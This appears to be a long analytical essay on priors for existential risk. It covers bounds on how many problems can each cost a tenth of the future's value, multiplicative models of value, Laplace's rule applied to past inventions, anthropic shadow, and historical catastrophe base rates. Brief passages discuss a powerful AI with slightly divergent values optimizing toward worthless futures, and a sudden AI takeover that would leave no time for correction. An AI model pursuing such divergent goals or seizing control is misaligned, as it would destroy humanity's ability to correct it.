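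Someone who already gives robust worlds a substantial probability can still put a limit on how many problems each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, taking all her uncertainty into account. If the chance of a robust world is 50%, then *R* is at least 50%, since the robust worlds alone contribute that much. Removing one such problem must therefore add at least 5.6 percentage points to *R* (0.5 ÷ 0.9 − 0.5). As long as the problems are separate routes to disaster, the gains from removing them one at a time can't total more than the 50 points lost, so there can be at most nine, compared with six when the problems were independent. Nine are possible if, for example, there is a 50% chance of a world with no problems and the other 50% is divided equally among nine worlds, each with a different problem that destroys everything.

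The result is much stronger for the original even odds between 100 problems and none. If AI would be one of the 100, removing it raises the expected value of the future from 0.5000133 to 0.5000148, so its overall *f* is about 0.0003%. The person can believe this and also believe there is a 50% chance that AI reduces the value of her world by a tenth. A simple average of 10% and zero would give 5%, but *f* compares total expected values. It therefore weights worlds by their value, and the fragile world contributes almost nothing to either total.

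Whether Christiano's prior should be low therefore depends on which of the two earlier readings one adopts. If the claim is about a person's overall *f*, with every uncertainty averaged in, his reply supports it for anyone who takes robust worlds seriously. His 10% estimate of the loss from AI is this kind of figure. If the prior is her forecast of what she would conclude after learning which kind of world she lives in, it is 50% in this example, and she would need evidence that fragile worlds are rare to lower it.

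## Whether a single flaw can cost most of the future's value

Christiano's limit is strict only if the remaining share, *R*, is large. Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe suggests it is, but his estimate leaves out futures in which humanity survives, avoids every obvious disaster and still achieves far less than it could have. In *No Easy Eutopia*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that most futures may be of this kind, because a single moral error could remove most of a future's value.

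The series divides the value of the future into two parts. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. *R* is the product of the two. If Surviving is 5/6, as Ord estimates, and Flourishing is 3%, *R* is 2.5%, which is low enough to allow for about 35 problems that each reduce expected value by a tenth.

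Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great". A future can score low without anyone in it having a bad life. In reply to a newsletter reader, Forethought explained that an "expected value of 1%" means 1% of the value of a best feasible future.

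### How a wonderful future could fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They then look for ways this world could still have lost most of its potential.

Civilization might stay too small. A galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than one solar system, yet the people in that solar system would have no reason to feel that anything was missing. People might also treat digital minds as property, so that vast numbers of beings live much worse lives than they could have. If those minds instead had full voting rights, they could soon outnumber human voters, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

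Acting on the wrong theory of wellbeing could lose just as much value. A civilisation devoted to friendship and achievement might waste most of its resources if only conscious experience matters, while one made up of blissful "happiness machines" might be nearly worthless if friendship and achievement matter in themselves. Suppose a civilisation has an even chance of acting on the right theory and gets a tenth of the possible value if it acts on the wrong one. Its expected value is 55% of what it could be, so this question alone has an *f* of 45%.

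Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that often no option is safe, meaning that none turns out well on most reasonable moral views. This is a weaker point than it may seem, because although whatever a civilisation does will be bad on some moral view, value is lost only if that view is correct.

Their historical evidence is more persuasive. Most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Today farmers keep tens of billions of animals in misery each year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Large moral errors that hardly anyone notices have been normal, but this history doesn't show whether such errors would last for millions of years.

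### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill explain how one flaw could do so much damage by treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1, and the future scores 0.5 on each. Its value is then 0.5⁵, or about 3% of the maximum. Raising any one factor to 1 would double that value, and lowering it to 0.25 would halve it. This future therefore has five problems, each with an *f* of 50%.

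Forethought's *Better Futures* sets out a version in which each score is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, like the survival chances in Gerig and colleagues' model. With five factors, the expected value is again about 3% of the maximum. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 3.4%, while one in a thousand is worth more than 48%. Even compared with a future worth 48%, the average future is worth only about 6.5% as much.

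Each factor still has an *f* of 50% after averaging over uncertainty, because perfecting one factor doubles the expected value. Averaging did make the problems small when a person was unsure whether she lived in a fragile or a robust world. If this model is right, a low prior is wrong for the factors that make up a good future.

When the future's value is the product of several factors, one very low factor can remove most of that value even if the average is high. In Forethought's example, five factors are between 0.87 and 0.99 and one is 0.03. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Fixing the one low factor would raise the product to about 0.71.

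However, the 3% figure is an illustration, not an estimate. Adding a sixth factor would halve it. The scores may also be correlated, since a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably better at population ethics too. If all five factors always share the same random score, the expected value rises from 3% to 17%, and perfecting one factor raises it to 20%. Each problem then has an *f* of 17%, which is still large but only a third of what it is when the scores are independent.

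Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with an analogy to human lives. Someone whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to the median than to the best lives. That is plausible, but the median life is worth more than 3% of the best one, so the analogy is better evidence that a single flaw can cause a large loss than that it can cause a near-total one.

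If value is a sum instead, one flaw can destroy only the value of the component it affects. With five equal components, each at half its maximum, the future has 50% of its maximum value. Perfecting one component raises this to 60%, so each problem has an *f* of 10/60, or 17%. With twenty such components, each *f* is under 5%.

Neither model fits everything people value. Consciousness looks like a multiplier, because without it there would be nobody to enjoy anything else. Beauty looks more like an addition, since a happy and free civilisation with ugly cities would still be worth a great deal.

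### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, made a stronger claim in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. "A single blow and all value shatters," he wrote, though he added that only some blows would do this.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a powerful mind with almost every human value except boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, might spend eternity deceiving itself. If it valued discoveries but not conscious experience, it might go on making them with nobody to appreciate them. He wrote in *In Praise of Boredom* that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or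 consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument for this. The closest he had seen relies on "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Suppose an AI's values differ slightly from ours. Among familiar options, the one it likes best is usually good by our standards too. But a very powerful AI searches a far larger range of options, and its ranking of those may be unrelated to ours. Its favourite future would then be no better for us than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless.

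Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, because it still has to be shown when and why the two sets of values diverge. He also points out that nothing in it is specific to AI. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on many everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the repeated experiences or comfortable illusions that Yudkowsky considers worthless.

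If every small difference in values were enough to ruin the future, almost anyone given complete control of it would ruin it by everyone else's standards. Carlsmith thinks many people would do much better than that. Anyone who agrees has to accept that some differences would not ruin the future, and then needs a reason to think an AI's differences would.

Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, who observed that Yudkowsky's examples all involve a very particular kind of mistake, the removal of an entire value. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine learning system trained on many faces makes different errors, and a face it generated would usually look like a face. She thought an AI that learned our values imperfectly might likewise produce a wondrous utopia, though not the best one we could have designed. How much value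 would be lost in such a future depends on how much better the best one is.

### The choice of value scale

On a linear scale, value rises in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that humanity could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. They also expect the best uses of resources to be much better than nearly all others, so even a civilisation that reached every galaxy could fall far short.

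A linear scale also ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guarantee of common-sense utopia, which many people find unacceptable. One way to avoid this is to adopt a bounded view, on which extra resources add less and less value as total value approaches a limit.

The choice can decide whether any large problems exist. Suppose five independent errors each waste half of the resources that remain, so that humanity uses only 3.1% of the total well. On the bounded scale in the table, a thousandth of the resources is already enough for half the maximum value. (The formula is *x* ÷ (*x* + 0.001), where *x* is the share of resources used well.)

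| | Linear scale | Bounded scale |
|---|---|---|
| Value that remains after all five errors | 3.1% | 97% |
| *f* of each error | 50% | 1.6% |
| Errors that cost a tenth or more | 5 | 0 |
| *f* of a separate 10% risk of extinction | 10% | 10% |

The errors are the same in both columns. The last row does not change because extinction leaves nothing on either scale. Someone with a bounded view can therefore dismiss many apparent moral catastrophes as minor losses, but not extinction risks.

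Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that on most bounded views, a single flaw can still remove most of the future's value. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. Over so small a range, the value curve is almost a straight line, so the view is linear in practice. A bounded view avoids this only if its limit applies to the difference humanity makes.

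Even then, much depends on how the view combines good and bad. If it limits each separately, a civilisation spread across all the stars could lose most of its value because of one star system's worth of suffering. The forgiving views subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. But on these views, if a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange.

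These drawbacks are real, but the linear view's preference for near-certain extinction is at least as hard to accept. It also matters little that only a few kinds of bounded view are forgiving, since one of them could be more plausible than all the others. In the EA Forum's *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* in April 2026, Moorhouse himself called rival views "not totally doomed". He also warned against treating a future worth 0.001% of the best as barren, because our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth no more.

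### Uncertainty about the scale

Someone unsure which scale is right might try averaging them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine three equally probable views, one unbounded and two bounded above. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the others. The simple average is about 0.53, high enough that at most five independent problems could each have reduced the value by a tenth. Christiano's reply about moral uncertainty is similar, because the views on which our prospects are good account for nearly all the value.

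The average assumes, however, that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. If the gap is instead 1,000 times larger on the unbounded view, common-sense utopia is worth (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 1,002, or about 0.17% of the best future. This change in how the moral theories are compared is alone enough to raise the maximum number of 10% problems from five to 60.

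Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the equal weighting because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under equal weighting, someone who learned this should have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former influence over choices whose effects she already knew. They are right that this seems absurd. But they call comparisons between moral theories very difficult and draw no firm conclusion about the correct rate. *R* could therefore be large or tiny even if everyone agreed about what will happen.

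The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises a more general doubt about longtermist calculations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, it argues that anyone who ranks possible futures must make big assumptions about what people will discover and come to value. This makes a precise estimate such as 3% hard to defend, but it makes confidence that *R* is large equally hard to defend.

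### Correcting errors over time

When Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how narrow the target is, they assume that nobody tries harder than people do today to find and promote the best outcomes. They leave the effects of trying harder to the next essay in the series, and they say that a narrow target does not make success unlikely. People might come to agree on the right values, or those who hold them might get most of what they want through trade and compromise.

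This could change the result. In the example with five factors at 0.5, each factor's expected score rises to 0.95 if later generations have an independent 90% chance of fully repairing it, early enough that the damage before then hardly counts. The future's expected value is then 0.95⁵, or 77% of the maximum. Each problem has an *f* of 5%, so none reaches 10%.

The abolition of legal slavery shows that societies can correct a very old moral error, but they may have fewer chances to do so in the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the first generation able to lock in its values could do so without reflecting on them, or that early settlers could claim nearly all the resources in space. In the example, a 10% chance of permanent lock-in before any corrections would reduce the value from 77% to 70%, an *f* of nearly 10%. Correction would make the separate moral problems smaller, but anything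 that might prevent it would become a large problem itself.

Grace saw AI risk partly in these terms. She thought that if AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on how quickly people can correct its faults compared with how quickly its influence grows. A sudden takeover would leave no time for correction, and she agreed that imperfect values would be a big problem in that case, though they would not obviously destroy all value.

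### A few very large problems

The examples so far mostly give every problem the same size. The sizes of real problems may have a heavy-tailed distribution, as wealth and city sizes do, with most tiny and a few enormous. Wealth and city sizes are only an analogy for threats to the future, but a heavy tail would affect the prior in a way that examples with equal problems don't show.

Suppose there are 1,000 independent problems, ranked by size, and that size falls with the square of the rank, so the second problem is a quarter as large as the first and the third is a ninth as large. Size here means −ln(1 − *f*), which is close to *f* for small losses and adds up across independent problems. The table shows each problem's *f* for two values of *R*.

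| Rank of the problem | *f* if half the value remains | *f* if 3% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 88% |
| 2 | 10% | 41% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 21% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.004% | 0.02% |

If half the future's value remains, two of the thousand problems each remove at least a tenth of it, so a problem drawn at random has a 0.2% prior probability of doing so. The average *f* is only 0.06%, but the largest problem removes a third of the future's value. If all thousand problems were equal, the average would be nearly the same, but no problem would remove close to a tenth.

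If only 3% of the value remains, four problems each remove at least a tenth, and the prior rises to just 0.4%. Most of the extra loss comes from the largest problems getting larger. Christiano's low prior can therefore hold for a long list of problems even if he is wrong about how much value remains, provided that losses are concentrated in the largest ones. It would fail for a short list of equally important factors, such as the five in Forethought's model.

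The prior may also differ between kinds of problem. If Surviving is 5/6, there can be at most one independent extinction risk of 10%, however low Flourishing is. That limit would stay the same even if many large moral errors could spoil a surviving civilisation. Someone who accepts Moorhouse and MacAskill's whole argument can therefore still start out doubting that a new technology has a 10% chance of ending humanity.

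## Estimating a rate from technologies that have never caused extinction

Christiano's low prior rests on arithmetic, but history might support it too. People have feared that several past inventions would end humanity, and none has. The past frequency of extinction is therefore zero, but that can't be the right estimate of the risk from the next such invention, since the same method would have made extinction look impossible after a single harmless one. Engineers face the same difficulty when they estimate the failure rate of a new type of valve that has never failed.

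### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a solution in the eighteenth century. Suppose every invention of a certain kind has the same chance, *p*, of causing extinction. Before looking at the record, a person thinks *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If none of the first *n* inventions causes extinction, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next one will:

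1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

For a given *p*, the chance that *n* inventions are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), and for *n* + 1 inventions the average is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next invention is harmless if the first *n* were, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The remaining 1/(*n* + 2) is the chance that it causes extinction. After 8 harmless inventions the estimate is 10%, and after 98 it is 1%.

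Laplace's even spread is one member of a family of priors, the Beta distributions. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). To update it, one adds the number of occurrences to *a* and the number of non-occurrences to *b*, so the two numbers work like a record of imaginary earlier cases. After *n* cases with no occurrence, the estimate is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Laplace's rule uses a Beta(1, 1) prior, which is like having already seen one extinction and one harmless invention. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is like having seen half of each.

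The method assumes that all the inventions share one *p*. In the model that Gerig and colleagues used, each threat had its own independent survival rate, so a civilisation that had survived nine threats still had only an even chance of surviving the tenth. With a shared rate, its chance would be 10 in 11. Real inventions probably fall between these two cases. Surviving one dangerous technology is some evidence of how hard it is to wipe out humanity, but perhaps not much evidence about a technology that works in a completely different way.

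### A count of threatening inventions

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) applied this method to the history of technology to find priors on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, and in particular from AGI that surpasses people. He went through a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story of how they might risk an extinction-scale catastrophe. He started from Beta(0.5, 0.5), so his estimate is 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*).

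He counted the past cases in three ways. First, he counted each invention separately. Second, he grouped inventions into fairly distinct categories and counted the categories. Third, he estimated how many past technologies he would have found threatening, using the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks. The numbers of cases in the table follow from his formula.

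| What he counted | Past cases | Estimated chance of extinction per invention | Rate that would give this record a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inventions | About 81 | 0.61% | 5.53% |
| Categories of invention | About 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Past threats inferred from emerging technologies | About 7 | 6.33% | 48.7% |

The estimates of the chance of extinction within fifty years of an invention differ by a factor of ten, although every row uses the same history. For the first ten years, the lowest estimate is 0.54%, which corresponds to about 91 inventions. It is probably lower than the lowest fifty-year estimate only because more inventions have been around for ten years than for fifty, so it isn't evidence about whether an invention becomes more dangerous with age.

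The last column shows the rates that Freitas-Groff finds hard to reconcile with the record. If each invention had a 5.53% chance of causing extinction, there would be only a 1% chance that all 81 were harmless. With seven inventions, the rate would have to be 48.7% for the record to be that unlikely, so seven harmless inventions can't rule out a very large risk. These calculations don't use a prior, and they don't imply a 1% probability that the true rate is this high.

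Freitas-Groff treats the rates in the last column as upper bounds. He expects his main estimates to be too high as well, because they start from a 50% chance of extinction and ignore all other information, such as humans having existed for hundreds of thousands of years.

### How much the starting prior matters

The next table applies three priors to the shortest and longest of these records. The third, Beta(0.01, 0.99), might suit someone who, before seeing any record, would have guessed that about one in a hundred threatening inventions would end humanity.

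| Prior | Estimate before any cases | After 7 harmless inventions | After 81 harmless inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 0.61% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% |

The highest estimate is about 900 times the lowest. Adding harmless cases lowers all the estimates, but it doesn't bring those from the last two priors any closer in relative terms, so the record can't be used to settle which of those priors is right. The estimate from Beta(0.5, 0.5) will always be 50 times the estimate from Beta(0.01, 0.99), even after a million harmless inventions, because each estimate is the prior's *a* divided by 1 + *n*.

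The choice of prior matters here because the event has never occurred, so the numerator contains only the imaginary occurrences added by the prior. If 3 of the 81 inventions had caused the event, the three priors would give 4.8%, 4.3% and 3.7%, and the choice among them would hardly matter.

Freitas-Groff similarly estimated the chance that an invention transforms the world, as writing and the Industrial Revolution did. The prior matters less here because some inventions have done so. His estimates still ranged from 1.25% to 17.8%, again depending on which inventions he included.

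None of these priors gives real weight to the possibility that no invention of this kind could cause extinction. Suppose a person gives a 50% probability to a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 50% evenly from 0 to 1. Her estimate is 1.2% after 7 harmless inventions and 0.015% after 81. It falls by a factor of 85, compared with about ten for the Beta priors, because each harmless invention also makes her more confident that the rate is zero. The record also doesn't determine whether her prior should allow for this possibility.

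### Which inventions belong in the count

Freitas-Groff admits his list is subjective. A stricter list would include only inventions whose dangers experts examined at the time, and a few such cases are well known.

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculations in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They concluded that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to spread, though they recommended further work.

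In 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of this work could go ahead with suitable containment. The biologists mainly feared creating new infectious or cancer-causing organisms, so it is debatable whether this counts as an extinction risk.

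Particle colliders are a clearer example. As Tegmark and Bostrom recount in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven led to a technical report on three possible disasters. Collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the earth, or a "strangelet" that converted ordinary matter into an exotic form. They might also shift empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and possibly destroy the universe.

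If these three are the only cases, the Jeffreys prior gives a 12.5% chance that the next such invention causes extinction, and Laplace's rule gives 20%. A stricter definition of a threat raises the estimate because it removes harmless cases from the record. The higher estimate is hard to accept because experts had specific physical reasons for thinking that the atmosphere would not ignite, and both calculations treat that outcome as if it were luck. It is also unclear whether colliders count as one case or whether each machine, or even each collision, should count separately.

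Another difficulty is that people took precautions in these cases. Biologists paused their experiments, and physicists would presumably not have tested a bomb that they expected to ignite the atmosphere. The harmless record is partly due to such care, so an estimate based on it applies to a new invention only if people will be about as careful with it.

Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls so far, and none has been black.

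If the urn is well mixed, a long run of white and grey balls is good evidence that black ones are rare. But people tend to invent weaker technologies before more powerful ones, so the black balls could be near the bottom. Suppose only 10 of Freitas-Groff's 81 inventions were powerful enough to have had any real chance of killing everyone. With the Jeffreys prior, counting only those 10 raises the estimate from 0.61% to 4.5%.

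It may also take a long time to learn whether a technology will cause extinction. Nuclear weapons have not done so, but they still exist, and a future war could involve far more of them than any past war. Under Freitas-Groff's fifty-year limit, an invention can count as harmless even if it does its damage in its sixtieth year.

### What an average rate implies about the worst inventions

Freitas-Groff's figures are averages across inventions, but they also limit how high Christiano's prior can be, which here is the share of inventions with at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. If the average chance is 0.61%, that share can be at most 6.1%, because a larger share would raise the average above 0.61% even if all other inventions were perfectly safe. If the average is 6.33%, the share can be at most 63%.

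The longer count therefore supports a fairly low prior, but the shorter one barely does. These ceilings also depend on the Jeffreys prior. With Laplace's rule, the ceiling is about 12% for the longer count and more than 100% for the shorter one, so the seven cases set no limit.

Even a long record without extinction is compatible with some inventions having been very dangerous. Suppose one threatening invention in 20 has a 20% chance of causing extinction and the others have none. The average risk is then 1% per invention, and the chance of surviving 81 inventions is 0.99⁸¹, or 44%. About four of the 81 would have carried the 20% risk, but nothing in the record would look unusual.

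The record also covers only extinction, so an invention that has reduced the future's expected value by a tenth in some other way still counts as harmless.

### Observation selection effects

A more basic reason to doubt a harmless record is that only survivors can examine it. However dangerous inventions are, no survivor can find that one of them has caused human extinction. This distortion is called an observation selection effect.

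*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that we underestimate the risk of catastrophes because we can only observe a past that we survived. In its example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years of human evolution, and humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such planets, about 50 have the eruption, and about 5 of those still have observers afterwards. Observers therefore exist on about 55 planets, and only 5 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

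The bias grows as the catastrophe becomes more lethal. If nobody could survive it, every observer would find no such catastrophe in their past, whatever its true probability. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly wipe us out. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the past that no observer could see.

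Their paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and they think that deep history generally provides little evidence about dangers people create. But if the argument applied to inventions, someone who started with the Jeffreys prior would learn nothing from survival, and would still give the next threatening invention a 50% chance of causing extinction no matter how many earlier ones had been harmless.

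Colliders are the exception that Ćirković and colleagues discuss. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth or moon. Ćirković and colleagues object that if one of those collisions had destroyed the earth, nobody would be here to notice. They add that a 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider repeated the mistake.

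### Whether survivors should correct for survival

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. On standard accounts of evidence, what we should believe depends on the evidence we have. It doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence.

The volcano example shows how his argument works. We can add another 100 planets where the chance of an eruption is only 10%, and suppose that a civilisation doesn't know which kind of planet it lives on.

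| After a million years | Planets with a 50% risk | Planets with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption, observers alive | 50 | 90 |
| Eruption, observers alive | 5 | 1 |
| Eruption, no observers left | 45 | 9 |

Survivors on the dangerous planets see too few eruptions in their past. But fewer civilisations survive there, 55 compared with 91 on the safe planets, so being alive is evidence of living on a safe one. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out. Of the 140 civilisations with no eruption in their past, 50 (36%) live on dangerous planets, and both numbers would be the same if eruptions had never killed anyone. A civilisation can therefore estimate its risk from its own history without correcting for the fact that it survived. Ćirković and colleagues calculated how misleading the record is on a planet whose risk is already known, whereas a real civilisation is trying to find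 out what its risk is.

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes the same point with a catastrophe that kills nobody but may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. The chance of having had a certain number of catastrophes and still seeing a blue sky is the chance of that number occurring multiplied by the chance that the sky stays blue after that many. Only the first depends on the catastrophe rate, so once the inhabitants know how many catastrophes have occurred, the sky's colour doesn't affect how they should compare possible rates. Replacing "the sky is still blue" with "we are still alive" leaves the mathematics unchanged.

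Someone could object that our survival is not ordinary evidence, because we could never have observed the alternative. Crisford tests this with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. She pulls the trigger and survives. If her survival were no evidence of which gun she had picked, she would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. Yet a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about 1 chance in 1,000, because she is certain to use the dangerous gun once. A way of reasoning that rates these strategies as equally good seems hard to justify.

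Crisford could make the anthropic shadow argument work only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets, and that we should think of ourselves as drawn at random from just the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. He thinks this choice of observers is arbitrary, and doubts that anyone could define "the same point" for alien civilisations.

Eli Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on the EA Forum, where readers tested its conclusion with further examples. One commenter, Trammell, considered a world that could last at most two years, with a yearly risk of either 50% or 10% that an eruption kills everyone. Someone alive in the second year should lower her probability for the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. The two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence both give this answer.

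Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the theories can disagree if two planets share the same unknown risk. One theory then gives about 38.5% and the other 35.7%. Both figures are well below 50%, so survival remains reassuring on either theory. Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, a separate and disputed argument that we are more likely to be in a world with fewer observers. Finnveden found this persuasive.

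The critics have the better case. A long run of harmless inventions is evidence that such inventions are not very dangerous, and the estimates from Beta priors need no special correction for our survival. For colliders, the risk can also be checked without relying on the earth's survival. According to Ćirković and colleagues, Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets. If disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the earth formed relatively late. This implies that the rate of vacuum disasters in our galaxy is below one in a billion per year.

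Trammell thought the original argument contained a sound idea, but that it had nothing to do with observers. If something possible has never happened, its past frequency of zero must underestimate its probability, whether it is extinction or rain in a dry place. In both cases, he wrote, the right response is to start with a prior and lower it the longer the event doesn't happen.

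## Rates from past catastrophes and from other species

Humanity has never gone extinct, but famines, epidemics and wars have killed large shares of the population often enough to be counted. Many other species have gone extinct, some after a more capable species arrived. Base rates from both records depend less on the choice of prior, but neither record measures the fraction of the future's value that Christiano had in mind.

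### Counting large catastrophes

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, counted the events that killed the largest shares of the world's population. (He published a revised version in 2023 as *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*.) He used a script to collect Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and to divide each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, only 17 of which killed at least 1% and lasted less than a decade.

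On these figures, the Black Death killed 27% of humanity and the Plague of Justinian 15%. No other event on the list reached 5%. Eleven of the 17 events (six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars) began after 1500, a rate of about two per century, or 2% a year. The Second World War was the deadliest of the eleven, killing 3.1% of humanity.

Steinhardt puts the rate of events that kill at least 10% at 0.2% a year, which implies a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. No event after 1500 came close to 10%, so this figure depends on a pattern he fitted to the whole list. Two plagues exceeded 10%, one in the sixth century and one in the fourteenth, which is a rate of 0.1% a year over about 2,000 years. The Jeffreys prior, applied to five centuries without such an event, also gives about 0.1%. His estimate is roughly twice what these simpler methods give, a small difference for a number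 of this kind.

Steinhardt warns that many of the death tolls are guesswork. He also thinks older events are missing, because the rate of catastrophes appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Chinese records have a similar gap. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* counts 247 entries about epidemics before the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368, and 5,091 from the Ming and Qing dynasties. The study notes that better record-keeping may explain part of the rise.

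### Extending the pattern to extinction

Among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, Steinhardt found that frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, so events ten times as deadly are a tenth as common. If *r* is the share of humanity killed, the yearly rate of events at least that deadly is

0.02% ÷ *r*

The formula gives 2% a year for *r* = 1% and 0.2% for *r* = 10%. Steinhardt stops there, but the formula can be extended to *r* = 100%, where it gives 0.02% a year, or about a 2% chance of extinction per century. A risk of that size would reduce the future's expected value by a tenth in little more than five centuries.

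The next table compares the pattern with the events it is supposed to describe.

| Share of humanity killed | Expected since 1500 | Actual since 1500 | Expected in the full list | Actual in the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 11 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| At least 2% | 5.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 5 |
| At least 4% | 2.8 | 0 | 4.3 | 3 |
| At least 10% | 1.1 | 0 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

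The pattern predicts the number of very large events in the full list well, but only because of the two plagues. It overestimates the number of large events since 1500. The missing older events may explain the difference. Chroniclers were more likely to record a plague that killed a quarter of humanity than a famine that killed 1%, and a list with too few small events makes large ones look relatively common.

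If frequency instead falls with the square of severity, the formula predicts 2.8 events since 1500 that killed at least 2% and 0.1 that killed at least 10%, which is closer to the record. Extending the formula to extinction gives a risk of 0.02% per century, a hundredth of the earlier figure. Seventeen events are too few to show which curve is right.

The 1/*r* pattern also fails for smaller events. It predicts a rate of 20% a year for events that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt found a rate of 8%. He suggests that historians may have missed some events, or that severity may follow a log-normal distribution. In that case, frequency eventually falls faster as severity rises than under any power law such as 1/*r*, so the chance of extinction could be far lower.

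More data would not necessarily help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers terrorism. Researchers have compiled a record of over 13,000 attacks across 50 years, and the death tolls follow a clear power law, the family of curves that includes 1/*r*. titotal thinks even this record is nowhere near good enough to estimate the chance of an attack that kills everyone.

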